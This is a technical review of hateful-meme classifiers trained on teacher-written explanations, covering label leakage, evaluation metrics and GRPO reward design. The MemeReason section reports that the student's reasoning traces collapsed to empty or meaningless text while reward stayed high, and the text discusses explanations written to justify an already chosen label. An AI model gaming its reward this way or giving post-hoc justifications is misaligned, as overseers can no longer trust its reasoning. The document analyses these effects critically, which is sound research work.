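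On ArMeme, the choice of model affected accuracy as much as the explanations did. Qwen2-VL-7B trained on labels alone reached 72.2%, against 72.1% for the two-stage Llama, although Llama had the higher macro-F1 (53.6 against 44.0).

The published paper claims gains over earlier systems of about 2.2 points on Hateful Memes and 1.4 on ArMeme. The February version had the same final accuracies but claimed gains of about 7 and 3 points. The Hateful Memes gain shrank because the researchers added a stronger 2023 system, which scored 77.7%, to their comparison. The Hugging Face page for the Qatar Computing Research Institute's *MemeIntel* still lists the larger gains. Even the smaller Hateful Memes figure should be read with care, because the comparison mixes results from different test files, including Kiela and colleagues' 69.5%, which comes from the test seen file.

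### An explanation that follows the verdict

The page also says that the student receives the image with its extracted text and must begin its answer with "Label:" and the classification, then start a new line with "Explanation:". A language model generates text from left to right, so the explanation cannot have led to the stated label.

The probability of a complete answer splits accordingly:

p(l, e | i) = p(l | i) · p(e | i, l)

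The first factor is an ordinary classifier, and the second is the task GPT-4o had, explaining a given label. This order avoids most of the train-test mismatch that affects a student that explains first, because the student, like GPT-4o, always has a label in view when it writes an explanation. Some mismatch remains because the student uses its own guess as the label, whereas GPT-4o was given the true one.

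When the student guesses the wrong label, it has been trained to argue for that label anyway, because every training example pairs a label with an argument for it. Kmainasi and colleagues show one such error, on a harmless meme that plays on a word for both a nationality and a species. GPT-4o's rationale describes a pun that targets no group, but the student labels the meme hateful and writes an explanation to match. At 79.9% accuracy, the student mislabels about 400 of the 2,000 test memes, so a moderator would often read a fluent argument for the wrong label.

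As with Mr.Harm, training on explanations may still have influenced the label by changing the student's weights. The explanations may also mention features that affected the classification, but we can't tell whether they do from the output order alone. Kmainasi and colleagues did not train a version that explains first, so their results don't show how much the label-first order raises or lowers accuracy.

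### References written from the test labels

GPT-4o also wrote rationales for the test memes, again with the true labels in view. Kmainasi and colleagues score the student's explanations by their similarity to these reference rationales. Their main measure, BERTScore, represents the words of both texts as vectors that depend on context, matches the most similar vectors and combines their similarities into an F1 score. They also report BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and METEOR, which matches individual words more flexibly.

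All three metrics give higher scores to explanations that resemble those GPT-4o wrote when given the label. An explanation can therefore lose points for identifying a different but valid problem with a meme, or for correctly explaining why a meme mislabeled "hateful" is harmless. A student model can also gain points by imitating GPT-4o's style. On Hateful Memes, BERTScore rose from 0.661 for the untrained Llama to 0.767 after single-stage training, and some of that rise probably reflects style and format.

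The scores also depend on whether the student chose the right label. Its explanation of the misread pun has a BERTScore of 0.626, while its explanation of a correctly classified meme in the same error analysis has 0.873. BERTScore measures only similarity to the reference, though Kmainasi and colleagues interpret the higher score as a sign of the model's confidence.

This dependence could account for the reported improvement in explanations. The two-stage student's BERTScore is 0.777, 0.010 above the single-stage student's, and it labels 4% more of the memes correctly. If a correct label typically added 0.25 to an explanation's score, as in the two published examples, the extra correct labels would produce the whole difference. Two examples are far too few to establish that average. Comparing explanations only for memes that both students classified correctly would test the idea.

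None of this inflates the classification accuracy. The student never receives the reference rationales at test time. A short program extracts the label from the student's answer, and the researchers compare it with the human label. Without the test rationales, the accuracy would still be 79.9%, but the researchers couldn't compute the similarity scores.

The test rationales could still contaminate later work, because many of them reveal the label of a test meme. Researchers who reuse the dataset, for example to add reinforcement learning as in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, have to keep those rationales out of both the training data and the classifier's input.

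## MemeReason (2026): label-informed reasoning traces and reinforcement learning

MemeIntel gives its label before its explanation, so the explanation cannot have led to the label. Some of the same researchers later trained a student model that reasons in writing before it gives a label. *Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes?* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, March 2026) presented the first version of this system, MemeReason. A longer paper in June changed the training reward and added Arabic memes. The student is Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open model with eight billion parameters that its developers had already trained to reason before answering.

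For each meme, the student writes a private reasoning trace between two tags, then a label, then an explanation of about 100 words for the reader. The target explanations come from MemeXplain, so GPT-4o wrote them with the true label in view, although the March paper calls them "human-written" at one point. The target traces are new, written by a second teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

### Independent reasoning with the answer supplied

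Kmainasi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 each meme's image and text, the annotation guidelines, the true label, and finer labels from Mathias and colleagues for the group attacked and the type of attack. To prevent "label leakage", Kmainasi and colleagues told the model to reason independently, "without copying or paraphrasing the reference explanations".

This instruction may stop GPT-4.1 from copying GPT-4o's wording, but it can't make the reasoning independent of a label in the prompt. Later experiments test how well such instructions work. The finer labels reveal even more, because only hateful memes have them and they supply most of what an explanation needs.

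Without the label, GPT-4.1 classified 71.3% of the test memes correctly, or 74.1% when prompted to reason step by step. At the higher rate, it would have misclassified about 2,200 of the 8,500 training memes. Like Mr.Harm's teacher, it still had to write an argument for the true label on those memes. MemeReason's format puts the label after the argument, which makes it look like a conclusion, whereas MemeXplain's rationales put the label first.

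Kmainasi and colleagues had two small open models rate the traces, which averaged 4.63 and 4.36 out of 5. In these ratings, "faithfulness" means that a trace describes only what is visible in the meme. This is useful for catching invented details, but it does not show how GPT-4.1 or the student reaches a verdict. The March paper acknowledges that traces distilled from commercial models can introduce "unfaithful reasoning".

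### From imitation to reward

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning. The student learns to reproduce the whole target output from the meme and its text, with the loss

L_SFT = −log π_θ(y* | c)

where c is the prompt, y* is the target trace, label and explanation, and π_θ is the probability that the student gives to that text.

MemeReason generates the trace before the label, so it is more exposed to train-test mismatch than MemeIntel. The label also contributes little to the loss compared with the long trace, as in Mr.Harm's single-stage versions.

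The second stage, GRPO, eases both problems. The student now writes from the meme alone, as it does at test time, and a program uses the true label only to score the output. Jungo and Fischer (2025) explain in *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* that this approach suits classification because a program can check a predicted class, so researchers don't need to train a separate model to judge the answers.

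For each meme, the student writes K = 16 outputs. The program gives each output k a reward R_k and compares it with the group:

A_k = (R_k − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A positive "advantage" A_k means that the output did better than the group's average, so training makes it more likely. A negative one makes it less likely. The full objective, averaged over memes, is to maximize

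Σ_k Σ_t min(ρ_kt · A_k, clip(ρ_kt, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · A_k) − β · KL

Here ρ_kt is the probability of token t under the updated student, divided by its probability under the student that generated it. Clipping this ratio, with δ = 0.2, limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The KL term penalizes drift from the student's supervised starting point. All tokens in an output share the same advantage, so the trace gets credit for a good label or explanation whether or not it contributed to them.

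The reward is a weighted sum, and the weights changed between March and June.

| Term | What earns the reward | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | A trace, label and explanation in the required structure | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Label | The correct class | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Explanation length | About 100 words | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| METEOR | Similarity to GPT-4o's reference explanation | 0.05 | 0.12 |
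| Trace length | A trace above a minimum length | none | 0.10 |

The explanation-length term is exp(−(L − 100)² / (2 · 20²)), which falls from 1 at 100 words to about 0.14 at 60. The trace-length term is 1 for traces of length 150 or more. Below that, it is exp(−(L − 150)² / (2 · 50²)), which is close to zero for an empty trace.

Suppose the parking meme has the label "hateful" and the student writes four outputs instead of 16. All four have the right format and 100-word explanations. The two with the correct label each score 0.5 on METEOR, and the two with the wrong label each score 0.3. One of the correct outputs has an empty trace, assuming the format check allows it.

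| Output | March reward | March advantage | June reward | June advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, full trace | 0.975 | +1.00 | 0.940 | +1.28 |
| Correct label, empty trace | 0.975 | +1.00 | 0.841 | +0.68 |
| Wrong label, full trace | 0.565 | −1.00 | 0.566 | −0.98 |
| Wrong label, full trace | 0.565 | −1.00 | 0.566 | −0.98 |

The output with no reasoning receives the same reward as the one with a full trace under the March weights, and a lower reward under the June weights. Training with the June weights still makes it more likely, because a correct label adds more to the reward than a trace does.

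### What the traces added

The June paper reports results on the Hateful Memes test unseen file and on ArMeme. Each GRPO row in the table lists the supervised student the run started from.

| Training | Hateful Memes accuracy | Hateful Memes macro-F1 | ArMeme accuracy | ArMeme macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT: labels and explanations | 77.0 | 0.75 | 64.2 | 0.43 |
| SFT: finer labels added | 78.1 | 0.77 | 69.3 | 0.51 |
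| SFT: traces added | 79.2 | 0.78 | 70.3 | 0.54 |
| GRPO from labels and explanations | 80.4 | 0.78 | 72.8 | 0.579 |
| GRPO from finer labels | 81.1 | 0.79 | 72.4 | 0.557 |
| GRPO from traces | 81.2 | 0.79 | 72.9 | 0.577 |
| GRPO from traces, with trace-length reward | 82.0 | 0.80 | 72.6 | 0.597 |

On Hateful Memes, adding traces to supervised fine-tuning raised macro-F1 from 0.77 to 0.78. Because these scores are rounded to two decimals, the actual gain could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points. The accuracies are reported more precisely and correspond to 22 more correct verdicts among 2,000 memes. A gain of that size would be unlikely to occur by chance only if the two student models' verdicts differed on fewer than about 125 memes.

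According to the March paper, the student with traces started from the finished finer-label student and trained for three more epochs (passes through the data), so the extra training alone might have produced the gain. A fair control would have trained the finer-label student for three more epochs without traces. The June paper reports identical Hateful Memes scores for all the runs the two papers share, but it describes five epochs instead of three and a frozen image encoder instead of full fine-tuning, so it is unclear which settings produced the scores.

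The comparison may not be between reasoning and no reasoning. Students without distilled traces trained with an empty trace before each answer, but Kmainasi and colleagues note that such a student can still reason at test time because its original developers trained it to.

GRPO nearly eliminated the difference. The run that started from the student trained with traces beat the run that started from the student trained on finer labels by 0.1 points, or two memes. On ArMeme, the student trained on neither finer labels nor traces finished with a macro-F1 of 0.579, against 0.577 for the one trained on both. GPT-4.1's traces may have given the student a better start, but the final classification scores show almost no sign of this in runs without the trace-length reward.

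Some kind of supervised training before GRPO did matter. GRPO applied directly to the original Qwen model reached a macro-F1 of only 0.75 on Hateful Memes and 0.33 on ArMeme.

### One seed, and a different balance of errors

The June paper tests most of the GRPO gains with a paired bootstrap, which compares both systems' macro-F1 on each of 10,000 random samples drawn from the test memes with repeats allowed. After correction for multiple tests, GRPO's gains over its supervised starting points were significant at the 5% level on both datasets, except in the Hateful Memes run that started from traces and did not use the trace-length reward (p = 0.12).

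These tests compare each GRPO student with its own starting point. They don't compare students trained with and without traces, or the two otherwise matching runs with and without the trace-length reward. Those two runs differ by 0.8 points of accuracy on Hateful Memes, or 16 memes.

A bootstrap over test memes also can't measure how much results would vary between training runs. The reported results come from a single random seed, 42. In the March paper's comparison table, two older systems have spreads of ±2.06 and ±1.09 points. A large pretrained model may vary less, but a one-point difference from a single run is weak evidence.

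MemeReason's final accuracy of 82.0% is 2.1 points above MemeIntel's, or 42 more memes classified correctly, but it misses more hateful memes. The June paper reports that MemeReason correctly identifies 72.9% of hateful memes and 87.5% of harmless ones. It therefore misses about 203 of the 750 hateful memes and wrongly flags about 156 harmless ones. MemeIntel's published scores imply about 140 misses and 260 false alarms.

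On Hateful Memes, a related Qwen model trained only on labels, with no explanations, reached 78.0% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.77, better than MemeReason's first supervised student but worse than the final system. On ArMeme, it reached 76.6% accuracy, four points above MemeReason, and Google's Gemma 3, trained the same way, matched MemeReason's macro-F1 of 0.597. None of these classifiers had GRPO training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of explanations from that of reinforcement learning. Running GRPO with only a label reward on a student trained only on labels would help separate the two.

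The June paper also tried GRPO on 2,000 unlabeled memes per dataset, rewarding outputs that matched the student's own majority answer. On ArMeme, macro-F1 rose to 0.612, a barely significant gain (p = 0.047). On Hateful Memes, the student came to answer "not hateful" more often, and the share of hateful memes it detected fell to 64.4%.

### Higher reward for less reasoning

In the March experiments, the student trained on traces began writing much shorter outputs during GRPO. The reward kept its explanations near 100 words, so most of the reduction must have come from the trace. Kmainasi and colleagues called this shortening of the trace, or chain of thought (CoT), "reward-driven CoT collapse". The June paper found the same pattern, most strongly on ArMeme, and reports that some traces became empty or meaningless while the reward stayed high.

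Accuracy did not fall as the traces got shorter. On Hateful Memes, it rose from 79.2% to 81.2% in the run without a trace-length reward. Much of the trace was therefore unnecessary for choosing the label, at least on average. If longer traces had helped the student choose correctly, outputs with shorter traces would have missed the label reward more often, and GRPO would have made them less likely.

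On mathematics problems, by contrast, reasoning earned more reward, and GRPO increased it. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models on such problems after switching off their thinking mode with an empty trace. The eight-billion-parameter model began to reason in its visible answer instead, and its responses grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens while its accuracy rose from 17% to 43%.

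The collapse doesn't prove that MemeReason's verdicts are independent of the trace. A few words, such as the name of the group under attack, might be as useful as a whole paragraph. Traces on the hardest memes could also be long even if the average is short. The training method may be partly responsible too, since *Thinkless* (2025), a study of models that choose when to reason at length, found that standard GRPO can lead to an excessive preference for short or long outputs. And before any fine-tuning, reasoning raised this student model's accuracy on Hateful Memes from 65.6% to 70.2%.

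The June paper stabilized the traces with a trace-length reward. In a thesis on the same system, *Enhancing Multimodal Meme Content Moderation with Reinforcement Learning*, Kmainasi (2026) writes that this reward "mitigates CoT collapse". It can work despite its small weight because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the outputs for a meme have the right label and similar explanations, they differ mainly in trace length, and an empty trace gets a strongly negative advantage.

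But the term measures only length. A student could choose a label immediately, fill the trace with a description of the picture and still get the full reward. The 0.8-point accuracy gain comes from one run and could be chance, though longer traces may have led to better verdicts.

A more direct test would give the trained student an empty trace and have it produce the label. Jungo and Fischer ran a similar test on their document classifier. The test would suit MemeReason well because the label comes immediately after the trace, so the student couldn't first reason elsewhere in its output, which Zhu and colleagues' models did. If most labels stayed the same, the traces could not be their main cause.

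### Explanations that resemble the reference

MemeIntel uses METEOR only to score explanations after training. MemeReason also uses it as a reward, so over many memes GRPO moves the student's explanations towards the arguments and phrasing GPT-4o used to defend the true labels.

Even at a weight of 0.05 or 0.12, small differences in METEOR can produce large advantages, because the division by the standard deviation applies here too. If four outputs all have the right label and differ only in METEOR, with two at 0.5 and two at 0.4, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for right and wrong labels in the March example. When the student labels a meme consistently, resemblance to the reference can therefore determine much of the update. The trace shares that advantage, so it also shifts towards whatever tends to precede a GPT-4o-like explanation.

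GRPO raised METEOR on Hateful Memes by 0.02 to 0.04 for the three supervised students. BERTScore, which was not part of the reward, stayed the same for two of them and fell by 0.01 for the third. The improvement of about 3% in explanation quality claimed in the March paper corresponds to a rise in METEOR from MemeIntel's 0.49 to 0.52, while BERTScore stayed at 0.78. At least part of the improvement may therefore come from imitating the references' wording more closely.

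The June paper cautions that BERTScore and METEOR are not "direct indicators of reasoning faithfulness or logical validity". One of its examples, a hateful meme mocking a sick child, illustrates the problem. Before GRPO, the student labels the meme harmless and explains that the caption is dark humor. After GRPO, it labels the meme hateful and cites the same picture and caption as evidence of a derogatory stereotype. The June paper attributes the change to better reasoning, but the example includes only the label and the explanation that follows it, not the reasoning trace.

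## ProKDA (2026): explaining before the verdict or in a separate stage

MemeReason learns its reasoning and its verdict from one target text, which Xu and colleagues argue limits such systems. Their system, ProKDA (Progressive Knowledge-to-Decision Alignment), trains a student on explanations first and on bare verdicts afterwards. They also used the same explanations to train students to explain and then judge in a single answer. The explanations lowered the accuracy of these single-answer students but raised accuracy in the staged training.

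### Explanations built from the label and Wikipedia

The teacher is GPT-4o in two roles, which Xu and colleagues call agents. A query agent receives the meme's picture and text, the hatefulness label and the attack target (the group under attack), and writes one or two short Wikipedia search queries. An answer agent receives the same material plus the retrieved text. The explanation consists of its answers to three questions: what the meme's text conveys, what the picture conveys, and what the two convey together.

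The label shapes the search as well as the writing. The query agent is prompted to write queries that connect the attack target to a stereotype, a form of discrimination or a historical reference. If the parking meme has the label "hateful" and the target "sex", the agent might search for the stereotype of women as bad drivers. Harmless memes in Hateful Memes have no attack target, so the choice of article can reveal the label before the answer agent writes anything. The printed prompt, like MemeXplain's, is worded only for hateful memes, although the pipeline also runs on harmless ones.

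### Learning the material, then the verdict

The students are Qwen2.5-VL models with three and seven billion parameters (3B and 7B below). In stage one, supervised fine-tuning teaches a student to write the label, the attack target and the explanation from the meme. In stage two, the same student learns to answer only "yes" or "no".

Stage three concentrates on memes that the student finds uncertain. After stage two, Xu and colleagues run the student on the whole training set and keep the memes for which its more probable answer falls below a confidence threshold. They then apply Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. Here the preferred answer y_w is the true label and the rejected answer y_l is the opposite one. The loss can be written as

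L_DPO = −log σ(β · [log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_θ(y_l | x)) − log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

where x is the meme with its prompt, π_θ is the student in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from the end of stage two. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the student's odds on the true label rise above the frozen copy's odds. Stage three therefore uses no explanations and amounts to more training on labels, limited to selected memes.

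Suppose the parking meme's label is "hateful" and the 7B student gives "yes" a probability of 45%. Its confidence in "no" is 55%, below the 60% threshold for that model, so the meme enters stage three. If its confidence in "no" were 95%, the meme would stay out, even though that answer is wrong. The threshold for the 3B student is 80%. Xu and colleagues report that these two thresholds worked best, but they don't say whether they compared thresholds on validation or test memes.

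### The same explanations in two arrangements

The explain-then-detect students learn to write the explanation between two thinking tags and then the label, while the label-only students learn to write only the label. The table gives accuracy on three benchmarks: Hateful Memes, MAMI (misogynous memes) and PrideMM (memes about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement).

| Student and training | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
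|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, explain-then-detect | 67.0 | 69.7 | 66.9 |
| 3B, labels only | 72.2 | 77.5 | 74.4 |
| 3B, ProKDA | 80.2 | 78.7 | 75.7 |
| 7B, explain-then-detect | 72.0 | 75.0 | 76.5 |
| 7B, labels only | 75.6 | 78.9 | 77.7 |
| 7B, ProKDA | 83.5 | 83.1 | 80.3 |

Explain-then-detect training scored lower than label-only training in all six comparisons. The gap was 5 to 8 points for the 3B student. For the 7B student, it ranged from 3.9 points on MAMI to 1.2 on PrideMM, a difference of only six memes out of 507. Mr.Harm's single-target versions had also scored lower than label-only training in 2023.

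Xu and colleagues then trained students with some of ProKDA's stages left out, on Hateful Memes only.

| Stages used | 3B accuracy | 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 63.4 |
| Explanations (stage one) | 68.5 | 74.7 |
| Verdicts (stage two) | 72.2 | 75.6 |
| Explanations, then verdicts | 76.5 | 81.9 |
| Verdicts, then DPO | 76.2 | 80.4 |
| All three | 80.2 | 83.5 |

Learning the explanations before the verdicts raised the 7B student's accuracy from 75.6% to 81.9%, or 63 more correct verdicts on a 1,000-meme test. Even if the two students never erred on the same meme, they would have disagreed on only 425, so the choice of test memes is unlikely to explain the gap. Variation between training runs is harder to judge because the paper gives one score per setting.

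The explanations add less when DPO is also used. For the 7B student, stage one adds 6.3 points without DPO and 3.1 points with it. Training with verdicts and DPO but no explanations reaches 80.4%, achieving more than half of ProKDA's total gain over label-only training.

Extra training may also account for some of stage one's benefit. Each stage runs for three epochs, so a student trained in stages one and two gets six epochs, while the label-only student gets three. Stage one's target text includes the true label, so the staged student trains on every label in both stages. More epochs of label-only training might not have helped much, since Xu and colleagues keep the checkpoint that does best on validation data, but they did not report a run that tests this.

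### Interference or mismatch

Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of explain-then-detect to interference between explaining and classifying. Kmainasi and colleagues similarly blamed conflicting gradients for MemeIntel's weaker single-stage results. Xu and colleagues think ProKDA avoids this interference by giving each stage a single objective.

A mismatch between training and testing would also produce the pattern. GPT-4o had the label when it wrote its explanations, but the explain-then-detect student has to start its explanation without it. ProKDA's student doesn't have to write an explanation before answering, because its test prompt allows only "yes" or "no".

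The two accounts predict different results in experiments that the paper does not include.

| Experiment | If interference is the cause | If mismatch is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Train explain-then-detect on answer-blind explanations | Still worse than labels only | Most of the loss disappears |
| Ask the explain-then-detect student for a bare verdict | Still worse than labels only | Most of the loss disappears |
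| Make the finished ProKDA student explain before its verdict | Little change | Accuracy falls |

The published comparison between explain-then-detect and ProKDA can't isolate the cause of any difference because several things change at once. Training becomes staged, the verdict no longer follows an explanation, and the student trains for more epochs. The study also has no explanations written without the label for comparison, since the teacher always saw it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, varied only whether the answer was shown, but they used reasoning problems instead of memes.

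The stage-one student's results slightly favour mismatch over interference. Its target combines label and explanation, so stage one is itself joint training, although the paper describes one objective per stage. Yet this student beat the explain-then-detect student, by 74.7% to 72.0% with the 7B model and 68.5% to 67.0% with the 3B model. It was apparently tested with the yes-or-no prompt, since the paper describes a separate prompt only for explain-then-detect. But it did worse than the label-only student at both sizes, as would be expected from interference, and the format of its target text also differed.

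### What related experiments add

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, came close to the second experiment in the table. They trained Qwen1.5 models on Chinese text tasks such as stance detection and topic classification, using rationales from a teacher that had the correct label. They also proposed a concrete form of interference, the one suspected in Mr.Harm's single-target versions: a loss averaged over all tokens lets the long rationale outweigh the short label. Their remedy computes the two averages separately and adds them:

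L = mean loss per label token + mean loss per rationale token

The table shows average scores over five tasks for the seven-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Verdict given at once | Rationale written first |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.5 | not tested |
| Rationale, then label | not tested | 80.0 |
| Label, then rationale | 84.4 | not tested |
| Separate tasks, one shared average | 87.0 | 82.0 |
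| Separate tasks, separate averages | 88.8 | 81.8 |

With separate averages, joint training did not harm immediate verdicts. The same trained model scored seven points lower when it wrote its rationale first. Most of the damage in this study therefore arose when the model was used, which interference during training cannot easily explain. The penalty for writing the rationale first shrank with model size, from 11.5 points at half a billion parameters to 3.7 at 32 billion.

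Mismatch is only one possible reason for that penalty. Shi and colleagues had annotators examine cases from two tasks where the model was right when it answered immediately but wrong when it wrote a rationale first. Most of the errors were misreadings of the text, and few were errors in logic. A rationale that covers the whole input gives a small model more chances to misread something, whether or not its teacher saw the label.

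Results on memes also suggest that hiding the label would not be enough. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied another explain-then-detect system in *ExPO-HM*. They fine-tuned the same two Qwen models on rationales that the models had written without the label, keeping only those that ended in the right verdict. Label-only training still did better, though the paper gives no scores for the comparison. This is close to the answer-blind condition that ProKDA lacks, but the rationales came from a small model instead of GPT-4o, and the filter removes memes that the model keeps getting wrong.

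Explaining first can even hurt a student that never trained on rationales. Mei and colleagues trained a 3B model only on labels, and its macro-F1 on Hateful Memes fell from 71.9 to 62.3 when they asked it to explain before answering. Some of that drop may come from asking a model trained on one-word answers for a long explanation. But Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, found a similar effect without fine-tuning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict lowered macro-F1 on Hateful Memes for six of seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which fell from 71.7 to 67.1.

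Joint training does not always interfere, either. *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLM for Domain Generalization* (2026), a study of image classification, found that training on both reasoning chains and direct label prediction raised accuracy by 1.8 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks, compared with training on reasoning chains alone.

These results indicate that much of the drop in performance comes from having a small model write an explanation before it answers. They do not show how much comes from the teacher's knowledge of the label. Interference may add to the drop, especially where long explanations dominate the training objective, but ProKDA's results can be explained without it.

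### Could the Wikipedia facts be responsible?

ProKDA's explanations contain retrieved facts that Mr.Harm's and MemeXplain's lack, and these facts might be why stage one adds so much in the staged version. The student has no access to Wikipedia at test time, but many memes draw on the same events, public figures and stereotypes, so facts learned from training memes could be useful on new ones. The facts can't explain why explain-then-detect training hurts and staged training helps, because both kinds of student trained on the same explanations.

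Xu and colleagues tested the retrieval only by asking judges to compare the pipeline's explanations of 100 hateful memes with ones that GPT-4o wrote directly from each meme and its label. Language-model judges preferred the pipeline's explanations more than 80% of the time, both for informativeness and for agreement with human-written reasons, and human judges showed the same trend. But the pipeline also imposes the three-question format, which could make explanations fuller without any retrieval. A direct test would train a ProKDA student on answers written without Wikipedia and compare its accuracy with the original student's.

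Another test could use a dataset where outside facts are unnecessary. Saha and colleagues built one, called MuPHI, from pictures and captions that are harmless alone and harmful together, with the harm recoverable from the pair itself. If stage one also helped there, the benefit could not depend on retrieved facts. So far only the single-answer arrangement has been tried on it. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B Qwen model on label-conditioned rationales followed by verdicts, with these macro-F1 scores:

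| Training | MuPHI | Hateful Memes | Harm-C | Harm-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 90.0 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 |
| Rationales and labels | 78.4 | 61.9 | 38.3 | 54.3 |

The rationales lowered scores on three of the four datasets and raised them slightly on Hateful Memes. The paper's prose gives different label-only scores for those three datasets (88.4, 78.0 and 74.5), but label-only training does much better on them with either set of scores.

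In one error on MuPHI, the student describes a meme's picture and caption correctly but misses what they imply together. The picture shows a machine with hundred-dollar bills coming out of it, and the caption reads "look like a million bucks". The student interprets the combination as a message of "financial empowerment", makes no connection to counterfeiting, and calls the meme harmless. Saha and colleagues conclude that the student learned a template for writing rationales instead of the inference that should lead to the verdict.

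### How people rated the explanations

Xu and colleagues also asked three master's students experienced in annotating hateful memes to rate the 7B model's explanations from 1 to 5. The reference reasons came from HatReD, the collection by Hee and colleagues.

| Quality rated | Original Qwen | After stage one | ProKDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 2.35 | 3.74 | 3.94 |
| Readability | 4.47 | 4.75 | 4.79 |
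| Soundness | 2.14 | 3.51 | 3.67 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.39 | 3.82 | 4.06 |

Most of the improvement came from stage one. Two language-model judges gave the same ranking. But all the rated memes are hateful, so a model that calls memes hateful more readily has an advantage, and an explanation that calls a meme harmless will score badly however well it describes the picture. The ratings also don't show how often ProKDA describes a harmless meme as offensive.

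The later stages did not damage the student's prose, but they may have made its explanations less consistent with its verdicts. In *CLSGen*, a study of medical text classification, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that training a model only to classify made its written answers agree less and less with its classifier's verdicts, starting well before the text broke down. Their classifier was a separate output layer, whereas ProKDA gives its verdict as a word, so the effect may not carry over. Xu and colleagues could check by asking ProKDA for a bare verdict and an explanation in separate prompts, and counting how often the two support different labels.

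## Systems whose teacher is not told the true label

The teachers for Mr.Harm, MemeXplain, MemeReason and ProKDA were all given the true label before writing their explanations. Three other systems avoid this. HARE has its teacher predict the label and keeps only the rationales that led to the correct one. ExplainHM has its teacher write an argument for each possible label of every meme. ExPO-HM has no teacher, and its student learns from rewards for rationales it writes itself. All three still use the true labels elsewhere in training.

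### HARE: keeping rationales that reach the right verdict

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *HARE*, worked on hateful text posts instead of memes. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a post was offensive and had it explain its answer step by step. They then gave it the post and its own rationale and asked it to classify the post. If that class matched the true label, the student trained on the label followed by the rationale. Otherwise the student trained on the label alone, so no post was dropped.

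This answer-blind version is called Fr-HARE. Another version, Co-HARE, adds human-written notes to the prompt for offensive posts, which name the group under attack and state what the post implies. Harmless posts have no such notes, so the presence or absence of notes reveals the label. Comparing the two versions gives a rough idea of how much that information helps.

Yang and colleagues trained five small student models on two collections of posts, SBIC and Implicit Hate. Fr-HARE beat label-only training in all ten comparisons, by 1.6 to 5.2 points of accuracy. Co-HARE beat Fr-HARE in seven of the ten, but its average gain across all ten was only 0.3 points. Revealing the label helped very little, perhaps because GPT-3.5 could classify about three-quarters of the posts correctly without it.

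Fr-HARE's gains also carried over to two hate speech datasets the student was not trained on, HateXplain and DynaHate. A student trained on SBIC with labels alone scored 64.4% on both, while the Fr-HARE student scored 70.7% on HateXplain and 68.1% on DynaHate. Part of the advantage may come from repetition. The teacher wrote four rationales per post for SBIC and eight for Implicit Hate, and all students trained for ten epochs. If each rationale made a separate training example, the HARE students saw each label several times as often as students trained on labels alone.

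HARE's student models give the label before the rationale, an order that worked better than the reverse in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments. The order may matter, since Mei and colleagues put filtered rationales before the label, and training on them did not beat label-only training.

### How many of the kept rationales are lucky?

The filter checks whether the teacher's label is correct but does not check the rationale. With only two classes, a teacher that guesses at random will be right about half the time, and the filter will keep the rationales for those correct guesses.

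For example, a teacher might label 100 memes, half of them hateful, with 60% accuracy. If it interprets 20 of them correctly and guesses on the other 80, it gets all 20 right, plus 40 by luck. The filter then keeps 60 rationales, 40 of which accompany lucky guesses.

In general, if the teacher either knows the answer or tosses a fair coin, it makes as many lucky guesses as errors. With accuracy a, the lucky share of the kept rationales is

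(1 − a) / a

With two options, the share of lucky rationales among those kept is two-thirds at 60% accuracy, about 35% at the 74.1% that MemeReason's teacher reached, and one-ninth at 90%. With m equally likely options, the share falls to (1 − a) / (a · (m − 1)), where a is the teacher's accuracy. On a five-way question, a teacher with 60% accuracy would have only 10 lucky rationales among every 60 kept.

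Real models' answers don't divide neatly into knowledge and random guesses, and a rationale that accompanies a lucky guess can still contain useful observations. But a model that isn't guessing can also reach the right verdict by a doubtful argument. Yang and colleagues discuss a joke post linking pet ownership to slavery. According to the human notes, it implies that Black people are inferior. GPT-3.5's rationale calls the joke offensive partly because it stereotypes white people. Yang and colleagues count this as a sign of nuance, but a moderator might reasonably count it as a misreading. The filter can't separate GPT-3.5's reading from the human one, because both end in "offensive".

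Sampling several rationales per post makes the problem worse if the filter judges each one separately. A teacher that guesses at random four times will get at least one verdict right 94% of the time, so nearly every post it doesn't understand still gets a rationale. A stricter filter could use the same samples but keep a post's rationales only if all four verdicts are right. In the example above, this would keep the 20 memes the teacher understands and about 5 of the other 80. It would work less well on a teacher with a consistent bias, because the guesses would not be independent.

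GPT-3.5 does seem to have been biased toward calling posts offensive. Its published accuracy and F1 on SBIC imply that reasoning step by step raised the share of test posts it correctly called offensive from about 45% to 50%, but cut the share it correctly called harmless from 35% to 23%. If the training posts were similar, about two-thirds of the kept rationales argued that a post was offensive. Yang and colleagues report that their students are sometimes too sensitive to potentially harmful words, which such a mix might cause.

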